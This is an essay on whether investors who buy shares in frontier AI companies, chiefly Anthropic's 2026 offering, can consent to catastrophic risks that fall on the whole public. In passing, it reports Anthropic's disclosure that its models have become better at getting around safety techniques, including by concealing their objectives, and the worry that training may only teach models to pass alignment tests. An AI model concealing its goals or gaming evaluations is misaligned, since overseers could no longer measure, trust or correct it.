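# Investor consent and public risk in frontier AI

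## The asymmetry and how consent works

Frontier AI companies, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their leaders and employees say the technology could cause a catastrophe, meaning death or destruction on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Anthropic and OpenAI also want to sell shares to the general public. People who buy shares agree to the chance of losing their money, but a catastrophe would affect everyone, and the great majority of people own no shares and never agreed to any risk.

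On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document in which a company describes newly listed shares to possible buyers. Alongside the usual warnings about competition and regulation, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes one that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, singled out as unusual: AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A reader alarmed by this warning can avoid the financial risk by not buying the shares. But they face the same physical danger whether or not they buy, because Anthropic and its competitors will go on building models regardless of one person's investment.

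### Who decides, who gains and who faces the harm

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018) analyzes such situations by distinguishing three roles that people can have in relation to a risk. Some people decide whether to take it, some benefit from it, and some face the harm. One person can hold several roles at once, and Hansson then looks for combinations that raise an ethical problem. A climber alone on a rock face holds all three roles. A factory owner who lives upwind of her own chimney decides and benefits, while the villagers downwind are only exposed to the smoke. The villagers have a complaint that the climber could not have, even if the factory is well run.

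At Anthropic, the board and the executives decide how fast to build and what to release. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the directors, and a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder business. Both hold special classes of shares that carry no economic rights. A member of the public who buys ordinary shares gets a stake in the gains and one vote per share, but others hold the majority of the votes. New shareholders are therefore mainly beneficiaries, with very little part in the decisions.

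The exposed public, meaning everyone who would suffer physically if the risk came about, is worse placed than the shareholders but better placed than the villagers. People who own no shares will also gain if AI produces new medicines or cheaper goods. In an extinction the directors would die along with everyone else, which gives them a strong reason to be careful but doesn't give anyone outside the company a say.

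### Estimates of the risk

How much the asymmetry matters depends partly on the size of the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's complaint was that the safety work at both companies is too weak for the pressure it operates under, not that it is fake. Coxon also argued that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. That last point is about Hansson's roles and would stand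 even if the safety work were much better.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger called the current risks low and made the 10% conditional on a lack of proper safeguards. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before, gave no number, but in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) he accused the industry of heading towards exposing everyone to unprecedented danger.

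These people know the systems well, but they have worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Nobody can check their numbers against a measurement either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the models to pass them.

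For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. Under the Delphi method, the experts gave ratings and reasons anonymously over three rounds, read one another's reasons, and could revise their answers. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as a global collapse of democracy. Assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. They gave the highest figure, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. When they assumed that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions, that figure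 fell to 12%, but five risks stayed above 10% and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

These percentages are not directly comparable to Amodei's or Hubinger's. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so many events that the Delphi panel would count as catastrophic would leave nearly everyone alive. Saeri and colleagues also warn against adding the 18 figures together, because the catastrophes are probably correlated, and they describe the numbers as summaries of expert belief. For extinction, they cite an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance from AI this century at roughly 3%. That is well below Hubinger's figure for a single decade, but it is still about a 1 in 33 chance of everyone dying.

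The panel's answers on who faces the harm are more useful here than its probabilities. The experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 for vulnerability and for responsibility. AI users and members of the public affected by AI scored 4 to 5 for vulnerability across nearly all the risks, but the affected public scored only 2 to 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators scored 4 to 5 for responsibility. The developers scored 3 to 4 for vulnerability, which came more from lawsuits, lost reputation and regulation than from direct harm. Saeri and colleagues note that the same gap exists in aviation and nuclear power, where passengers and neighbours are vulnerable and engineers are responsible. Binding standards, enforcement and liability make up for it in those industries, but for AI these are only beginning or do not exist.

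Estimates for today's models are far lower. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems, reviewed Anthropic's risk report in two parts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's misaligned models was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models could not yet do enough damage, which is less reassuring than evidence that the safeguards work. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and covered the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but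 thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. None of this contradicts Hubinger, because the high estimates are for systems that the companies are still trying to build.

Some critics reject the whole subject. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that executives talk about the end of civilization to draw attention away from documented harms such as discrimination, polluted information and deepfakes, which regulators were about to act on. On this account, AI companies flood the debate with future dangers that only they can manage, much as tobacco companies responded to damaging evidence by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril points out that executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not keep to one themselves. In Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026),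 an Associated Press report on the resignation, sceptics see the same warnings as a way to make the products seem all-powerful, while Coxon denies that the posts were a "marketing stunt".

The theory about motives fits an executive with something to sell but fits poorly with a researcher who resigns and leaves the industry. It also cannot show that the risk is small, since people sometimes say true things for profit. Kayser-Bril does establish that talk of extinction can crowd out attention to other injuries. These also fall on people who did not consent, since an investor who buys shares cannot agree to a deepfake on behalf of the person shown in it.

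### How consent works

Consent can turn a burglary into a visit and an assault into surgery. On the standard account, as Ichikawa (2022) describes it in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, consent is a way of giving permission or waiving a right. It operates on claims. A person has a claim against others when those others owe that person a duty, and the change that consent makes has three steps:

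1. *A* has a claim against *B* that *B* not do some act *x*. This is the same as saying that *B* owes *A* a duty not to do *x*.
2. *A* consents to *B*'s doing *x*, and so gives up the claim.
3. *B*'s duty to *A* lapses. If *B* now does *x*, *B* does not wrong *A* in that respect.

Suppose *A* is a patient, *B* is a surgeon and *x* is an incision. Before the patient agrees, the incision would violate the patient's claim not to be cut; afterwards it would not. The words "in that respect" matter because the patient has agreed to an incision but keeps the claim that the surgeon be sober. The steps also mention only *A* and *B*, and Ichikawa gives an example that shows why. Someone invites you to a party that you have promised a friend not to attend. Because the host invited you, you do not wrong the host by going. You still break your promise to the friend, and the host cannot change that because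 the claim belongs to the friend.

The same steps apply to risks. Imposing a risk on someone means acting so that they face a chance of harm they would not otherwise face. If people have a claim that others not endanger them, they can waive it, as boxers do when they step into a ring.

Dougherty's encyclopedia entry *Consent* lists the conditions under discussion: the person must be informed, free and competent. If any of these fails, the person keeps their claim even if they said yes. A patient who agrees at gunpoint is informed and competent but not free. A small child may be free, and may even have heard the facts, but lacks the ability to weigh them. Competence determines whether a person should be asked for consent at all. Disclosing a fact to someone does not ensure that they understand it, and *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* makes understanding a separate requirement because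 a competent person who agrees voluntarily may still not grasp what they are authorizing.

Medicine adopted these requirements after its worst abuses. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to cruel Nazi experiments, made the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*). That consent must come from the person being experimented on, so an experimenter who had only the signed agreement of the hospital's donors would not have met the requirement.

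Even valid consent covers some things and not others. In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) defines the scope of consent as the range of actions that a person permits by giving it. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of an owner who agrees to let a friend stay in a summer home. The question is whether the owner has also agreed to let the friend bring a partner or a dog.

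Philosophers disagree about what determines the scope of consent. On one view, the owner's intention is enough, so the friend may bring the dog if the owner meant to release them from the duty not to. On another, the owner must also communicate that intention. Dougherty rejects both. Suppose the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but the friend has a labrador. The labrador seems welcome, even though the owner never formed an intention about labradors. Dougherty concludes that consent covers an act if the evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that the owner meant to cover it. The relevant evidence includes what the friend ought to seek out, for instance by asking.

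Ichikawa objects that Dougherty's principle conflates two duties. In one example, a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor is unsure what the patient meant. Under Dougherty's principle, the biopsy is outside the patient's consent until the doctor makes enquiries and inside it afterwards, even though the patient may have done nothing in between. Ichikawa finds it more natural to say that the patient consented all along and that the doctor had a further duty to check. That seems right, and the difference matters for deciding what a shareholder has accepted. An investor who skims a warning about extinction and clicks "buy" presumably has no intention about their own physical safety.

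These views disagree about which of the friend's acts the owner has permitted, but they all hold that permission releases the friend only from duties owed *to the owner*. So even on the most generous reading, "make yourself at home" doesn't allow the friend to park on the neighbour's lawn.

An old legal maxim expresses the central idea, *volenti non fit injuria*, or "no wrong is done to the willing". In common-law countries, it is a defence against claims by people who knew of a risk and freely agreed to run it. Courts have applied it narrowly. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a labourer knew that a crane was swinging stones above his head and kept working until one fell on him. The House of Lords held that he could still sue, because knowing about a danger is different from agreeing to bear it. The defence also applies only to the person who agreed, not to anyone else the stone might have hit.

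### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a passenger in the back of a taxi with their two closest family members. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passengers sensibly decline.

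Suppose they all said yes instead. If they are competent adults who understand the odds, and nobody is pressuring them, the driver does not wrong them by jumping. The jump may be idiotic, but they have given up their complaint against being endangered.

Now suppose that the passengers are a sister, who agrees to the jump, and her brother, who refuses, and that a pedestrian is standing on the quay below, where the car would land if it fell. The sister's consent is fully valid, so the driver would not wrong her by jumping. He would wrong her brother, who has his own claim not to be endangered and has refused to waive it, and the pedestrian, whom nobody has asked.

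If the sister offers to pay triple the fare, the driver has a motive to jump but still lacks permission from the brother and the pedestrian. The brother's claim would be just as intact if he were in a minibus with nine willing sisters, unless he had agreed beforehand to go along with a vote. If the sister had a financial stake in the taxi and accepted that she would lose it if the car sank, her consent would be real, but it would cover only her own money and leave the brother's and the pedestrian's claims unchanged.

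The brother's refusal works as a veto only because the jump would take him along. If he got out, the driver would owe him nothing more on this point, but would still have to consider the pedestrian, who could step aside if someone shouted. Many everyday conflicts over risk end this way, with the unwilling moving out of danger, but nobody can move away from a catastrophe that covers the planet.

Reasons other than consent can also justify the jump. If a passenger were bleeding to death and the hospital lay across the canal, the driver might have a reason to jump despite the refusal. He would need to defend that reason on its merits, without relying on the sister's consent.

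Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to release the model GPT-5 when Häggström was writing. He grants three differences. The taxi passengers know the probability, but nobody has a reliable one for a new AI model. The stakes are far larger on both sides, since GPT-5 might do much more good than saving five minutes, and eight billion lives are at risk instead of four. And the driver asks the passengers, whereas Altman has asked very few people or none. Häggström thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. He is plainly right about the asking. The unknown probability is a weaker reason, because someone could believe the true figure is negligible. Häggström replies that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that they have not done so. He puts the current risk in double-digit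 percentages.

### When one person may consent for another

If the brother were six, he could not validly consent to the jump or to anything else as serious, and somebody would have to decide for him. One person's decision can stand in for another's consent in certain recognized ways, and each of these ways gets its authority from a particular source.

A guardian decides for a child until the child grows up, or for an adult who cannot make the decision themselves. The guardian has this power because the person cannot decide and the guardian has a duty to look after their interests, and that duty limits what the guardian may agree to. If the sister is her brother's guardian, she may put him in a taxi, because children need to get to places and ordinary traffic is safe enough, but she may not agree on his behalf to a 1% chance of drowning so that she can be five minutes early.

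An appointed agent acts for someone who could have made a decision but chose to hand it over, as people do when they sign a power of attorney or name a relative to speak for them in hospital. The agent's authority comes from that person's earlier consent and is limited to the terms of the appointment. The person can withdraw it while they remain competent. Someone they never appointed cannot agree to anything in their name, however well informed or well meaning.

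An elected government can also expose people to risks that some of them oppose. Any speed limit above walking pace, for example, will lead to some deaths. The government's authority to set one rests on a procedure in which citizens have equal votes, can argue and organize, and can remove officials who decide badly. Whether this amounts to *consent* is open to dispute, because a citizen who voted against the speed limit must still live with it. Häggström reports that Hansson would not use the phrase "informed consent" for any arrangement in which individuals cannot opt out. It may be better to say that a legitimate government can sometimes impose a risk without each person's consent than to say that it consents for them. Its authority also mostly stops at the border, and a voter in Nairobi has no part in electing the Congress that regulates a company in San Francisco.

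## What investors agree to when they buy shares

A company that sells shares needs each buyer's agreement, whereas an elected government asks its citizens for their votes every few years and then acts for all of them. US securities law sets out in detail what the company must tell buyers before they agree.

### From prospectus to ownership

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent a confidential draft of its registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the United States. The SEC could then comment before the public saw the document. The October 26 version still left the price and number of shares blank. On November 18 the SEC declared the registration effective, which allowed the sale to go ahead, and Anthropic set the price at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Trading on Nasdaq began the next day, and the shares finished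 that day at $97, according to *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026).

Anthropic's offering closed on November 20 with 1.127 billion shares sold (Anthropic, 2026). At $83 each, the shares raised about $93.5 billion, of which roughly $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold part of their holdings. It was the largest initial public offering ever, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), and the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for small investors. If that percentage applied to every share sold, small investors could have bought about $19 billion worth directly.

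Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Bhuiyan gave a lower figure of $1.3 trillion for the following day, although the share price had risen. The two figures are probably based on different numbers of shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) describes the $1.5 trillion as "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares the company may still have to issue, such as to employees with stock options. On either count, new shareholders bought less than a tenth of Anthropic in the offering.

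The SEC checks whether a company has disclosed enough and leaves buyers to judge whether the shares are worth having. Its declaration was therefore not an endorsement, and Anthropic states on the front page of the prospectus that no regulator has approved the shares or "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. The SEC also does not review whether the business endangers other people, so nobody can treat its decision as permission from the public.

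### What risk factors are for

SEC rules require companies to include a risk factors section describing the material reasons an investment might be speculative or risky. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court added that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both how likely it is and how much it would affect the company.

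A rough calculation, which the court didn't ask for, shows how the test works. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event that would make Anthropic's shares worthless. At the offer price of $83, the expected loss is 83 cents a share. For the whole company, worth $1.5 trillion, it is $15 billion, which any reasonable investor would want to know about.

A shareholder would lose the same amount whether Anthropic were bankrupted by an accounting scandal or by an engineered pandemic that also killed a billion people. If each has a 1% chance of happening, each costs the shareholder an expected 83 cents. The deaths affect this sum only through their effect on the share price. Human extinction would destroy the value of government bonds, houses and cash as well as shares, so an investor who fears it has no financial reason to prefer bonds to Anthropic shares, though they may well have other reasons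 to care about it.

Listing risk factors also protects the company. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue if the registration statement misstated or omitted a material fact, unless they knew the truth when they bought. They need not prove that the company meant to deceive them. Buyers can't later accuse a company of hiding a danger it disclosed, which gives its lawyers a reason to write long lists. A hospital consent form similarly both informs the patient and protects the hospital. But Section 11 gives no claim to someone who is injured by a model and owns no shares, however badly the prospectus described the danger.

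Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's list of risk factors at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, the owner of Facebook, when it went public. Reading Anthropic's list at 240 words a minute would take nearly five hours. SEC rules require a summary of no more than two pages when the risk factors run past 15 pages. They also treat the final prospectus as delivered to buyers once the company has filed it with the SEC, so a buyer can complete the purchase without opening it.

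Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research praised the disclosure rules for letting people understand what they are financing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The rules do make that possible for anyone with a few hours to read the disclosures, but they don't ensure that buyers understand them.

### Catastrophe as a cost to the business

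When Anthropic describes a disaster in its risk factors, it also explains how the disaster would hurt the company. Ortutay gives several examples. If the models improve faster than the safeguards, Anthropic expects more "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". If a competitor's model causes the disaster, Anthropic expects a public backlash and sweeping regulation that could damage its own business too. Anthropic also writes that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. According to Nolan, the company says this may reduce its ability to measure how well aligned the models are. It also doubts that the insurance industry could cover a catastrophic incident.

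The warning is about the reader's money, and it mentions danger to their life only as a cause of financial loss. This limits what a reader can be said to accept. The narrow focus doesn't prove callousness, because risk disclosures call for it. A chemical company that lists floods among its risk factors likewise writes about its factory and leaves out the town downstream.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentary on the filing, identifies Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI systems to do the research that produces better ones. Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. It also warns, in passages that Ortutay quotes, that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Investors can therefore lose money if Anthropic automates its research too slowly and falls behind its rivals,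 or too fast and loses the ability to check new models. Only the second outcome could be a catastrophe for people outside the company.

Readers disagree about how candid the filing is. Mills ranks its risk factors among the most extreme in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly, treating alignment mostly as a routine technical matter and trying to sound like a normal company. Both judgments seem fair. The warnings are startling compared with a software firm's, but they are mild given how dangerous Amodei, the chief executive, thinks the technology is. An investor who relied on the prospectus alone would probably be less worried than he is.

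In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, notes that the prospectus developed after the railway manias of the nineteenth century to tell investors what could go wrong for them. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic also file a "Public Risk Statement" about how its products could harm everyone else.

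The proposal draws on a register of AI harms that Chakravorti compiled with the charity Oxfam. Its 103 entries record who was harmed and whether remedies exist. They describe, for example, a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a doctor in Poland whose skills declined through reliance on an algorithm, and a content moderator in Kenya who had to label traumatic material. Chakravorti compared the register with the prospectus and found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. A Public Risk Statement would have to report who checks the AI's work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

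Anthropic already publishes a statement on public benefit because Delaware requires companies with its legal form to give shareholders one at least every two years. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first of what the company says will be annual reports. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". Chakravorti objects that the company's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

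A Public Risk Statement would be an improvement, particularly for harms that are already happening and can be counted. It would help less with extinction, for which there is no settled method of measurement. Workers and regulators could use better information to protect themselves, but receiving it would not amount to consent, because the public would have no right to refuse the risk as a reader of an ordinary prospectus can refuse to buy shares.

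### What buyers receive and what they give up

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only Class A was for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out. The classes separate money from control to an unusual degree:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public buyers and other investors | One per share | Yes |
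| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders' company | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that Anthropic warns buyers that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers.

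The trust has limited control over its majority on the board. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* how the seven seats are filled. The trust elects three directors by itself. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders have a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie. But it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees cannot determine everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

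Financially, buyers get a share of whatever value is left after the company has balanced their interests against other people's. Mowshowitz notes that they should expect no dividends and that Anthropic does not promise to maximize its profits. According to Ortutay, Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, a stake that would be worth about $75 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. If it issues new shares for this purpose, existing shareholders will each own a slightly smaller part of the company. Anthropic made the pledge before the sale, so buyers could have known about it.

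### OpenAI's donation warning

OpenAI once warned its investors that its mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a business under the nonprofit to raise money. The business capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. In its agreement with investors, OpenAI advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would have after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people).

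This is hard to improve on as consent to financial loss, but it did not stop investors from defending their money. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The case is an imperfect test, because an independent review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, and nobody had asked the investors to pay for a specific safety measure. Still, agreeing that they had no right to a profit left the investors free to use whatever influence they had.

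In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the arrangement with a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary, uncapped shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint every director.

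### Releasing managers from the duty to pursue profit

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that means its investors' consent can benefit other people. Shareholders in an ordinary Delaware company are entitled to have its directors run it for the shareholders' financial benefit. Investors give up part of that entitlement when they buy shares in a company whose charter gives it other aims as well. The directors then do not wrong these investors if they forgo profit to be careful.

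*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) shows why the charter matters. eBay owned about 28% of the classified-advertising website craigslist, whose two controlling shareholders ran it as a community service and had little interest in making more money. They adopted a takeover defence, partly to preserve that culture, and eBay sued. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck the defence down because directors of an ordinary for-profit company cannot justify a policy that openly aims at something other than shareholder value. eBay knew how craigslist operated when it invested, but it did not waive its claim by investing, much as the labourer in *Smith v Baker* did not waive his by working under the crane.

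Suppose an AI company's directors are considering delaying a new model by six months. They estimate that the delay would cost $20 billion in sales, save the company $5 billion in expected lawsuits and lost customers, and spare people outside the company $100 billion in expected harm. Directors of an ordinary company could probably still choose the delay, because courts rarely second-guess business decisions and the directors could cite the company's reputation. But by their own estimates the delay would cost shareholders $15 billion, and they could not openly give the $100 billion in avoided harm as their reason. Directors of a public benefit corporation can record that reason in the minutes, and their shareholders have agreed to be made worse off in this way.

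In 2022, Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter for far more than its directors' advisers thought it was worth. Gadinis argued that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had considered Musk the wrong owner for a public forum. A public benefit corporation, by contrast, can turn down such an offer for the public's sake.

The Delaware statute is careful about how far this goes. Apart from the duty to balance the three interests, its main provisions, in Sections 365 and 367 of the state's corporation law, are these:

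- Directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit or of the outsiders' interest in how the company behaves.
- A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties to shareholders if it is informed and disinterested, and if it is not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it.
- Only shareholders may sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

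At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Someone with ten shares could sue to enforce the balancing duty only by joining with other shareholders, and someone with none could not do so at all, even if the directors had ignored a serious danger to that person. Outsiders keep whatever rights they have under ordinary accident and negligence law, but the balancing duty gives them no others.

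There is a reasonable case for the restriction, because a frontier AI company affects billions of people with conflicting interests, and its directors could hardly decide anything if every one of those people could sue them. But the restriction leaves enforcement to investors, who mostly gain when the company is less cautious. An investor who cares about the public could sue on its behalf, and perhaps one will, but they would have to pay for a lawsuit that would lower the value of their own shares.

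The release allows directors to be cautious but leaves that choice to them. In the example of the six-month delay, directors who studied the figures carefully and launched on time would probably satisfy the statute too, since it requires them to consider the $100 billion but doesn't specify how much weight to give it. Since 2020, the statute has also provided that owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision. A director whose fortune is in the company's stock can therefore count as disinterested.

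Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and reads it as saying that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. Even if that reading is right, an investor would have a weak case for complaining that they hadn't agreed to a long, expensive pause. Dougherty holds that consent covers what the evidence supports, and Anthropic states on the prospectus's front page that the law requires it to balance shareholders' interests against those of people it affects. An investor who reads that and buys shares has accepted that the balance may go against them, even if they privately hoped it wouldn't.

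We don't yet know how directors will behave when the costs are high. The listed public benefit corporations that Ortutay names, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic and don't sell anything that could cause a catastrophe. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit conflicts with profit, for instance if Chinese competitors attract customers by dropping safeguards.

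### The attorneys general's conditions for OpenAI

OpenAI's investors have had to give up more than Anthropic's. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could demand this because a charity controlled the company, and state attorneys general protect charitable assets on the public's behalf. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring in a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, set conditions in a memorandum of understanding with the company.

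Under these conditions, the directors of OpenAI's business may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. In the example of the six-month delay, they would have to ignore the $20 billion in lost sales, which Anthropic's directors would have to weigh against the harm to outsiders.

The conditions also keep the Safety and Security Committee inside the Foundation. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may attend the business's board meetings as an observer but may not be a board member.

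These terms are stronger than a duty to balance, but they have gaps. Somebody has to decide which questions count as safety and security, and nearly every decision about when to release a model involves both safety and money. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except the committee's chair also sat on the board of the business. A researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) argues that the directors are "not really constrained any more" than their predecessors were in 2023. This is an overstatement legally, since an explicit ban on considering profit gives the attorneys general something definite to enforce, but it could easily turn out to be right about what directors will do under pressure.

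The ban also has a different origin from the release that Anthropic's investors gave. The demand for caution came from officials who answer to voters in two states. The investors, whose money was at stake, had to consent, and they then accepted the ban as a condition of holding uncapped shares.

### Savers who never chose the shares

Many people will own part of Anthropic without having decided to. An index fund buys shares in a published list of companies, such as the hundred largest non-financial companies on Nasdaq, in proportion to each company's size. Since May 2026 Nasdaq has been able to add a very large new company to that list after 15 trading days, which for Anthropic means around December 10. Funds that follow the list will then have to buy the shares, whatever their managers think of the prospectus.

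An employer may pick a saver's pension plan, while trustees pick the funds, an index firm sets the rules for which shares they hold, and a manager places the order. Many employers enrol their workers automatically, so people can become investors without taking any action. A worker in such a plan probably hasn't read any of Anthropic's risk factors and may not know that the fund holds its shares. If the pension promises a fixed income, the worker has no choice of investments.

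A saver who picks an index fund authorizes the manager to buy whatever is in the index, including Anthropic if it is there. This consent is thin, but it may be enough for financial risk. Pension trustees are closer to guardians than to appointed agents like the fund manager, because members often cannot choose or dismiss them, and the law limits them accordingly. ERISA, the US statute on private pensions, requires trustees to act solely in the interest of the plan's members, to provide them with benefits. Trustees may buy shares in a company that could sacrifice some profit, if the price is fair and the holding is a sensible part of the portfolio, but they may not donate members' savings to AI safety.

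Savers in broad funds would also have a selfish reason to free Anthropic's managers from having to pursue profit. Suppose that 3% of a pension is in Anthropic and 97% is in other companies. If a reckless model release raised Anthropic's value by 10% and lowered everyone else's by 1%, it would add 0.3% to the pension and take away 0.97%. The saver would be better off if Anthropic waited. An investor who held only Anthropic shares would gain 10% from the same release, so the savers, who have the least say in buying the shares, may have the most to gain from caution. They would probably agree to free the managers if asked, but predicting that they would agree is not the same as getting their consent.

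Savers who invest through funds usually don't control the votes that come with the shares. Fund managers cast most of those votes, although some large firms now let savers choose between several voting policies. At Anthropic, consulting every saver would make little difference, because the founders could still outvote all the fund managers.

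## How limited liability divides the losses

Savers whose funds buy Anthropic's shares have little say in the company, but limited liability means they can't lose more than they put in. Shareholders do not owe the company's debts, so someone who pays $100 for stock "risks that $100, but no more", as Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) put it in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*. If a company does more damage than it can pay for, the people it harmed bear the rest of the loss.

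### Who pays after an accident

Suppose a company causes harm worth *H*. It has assets worth *A*, and liability insurance that pays up to *I*. If a court orders the company to pay for all the harm, the loss falls as follows:

1. The insurer pays up to the policy limit, *I*.
2. The company pays from its own assets, up to *A*, and goes bankrupt if that is not enough.
3. The shareholders lose the value of their shares but owe nothing more.
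4. The victims recover at most *A* + *I* and bear the rest, which is max(0, *H* − *A* − *I*). This is zero if the company and its insurer can cover the harm.

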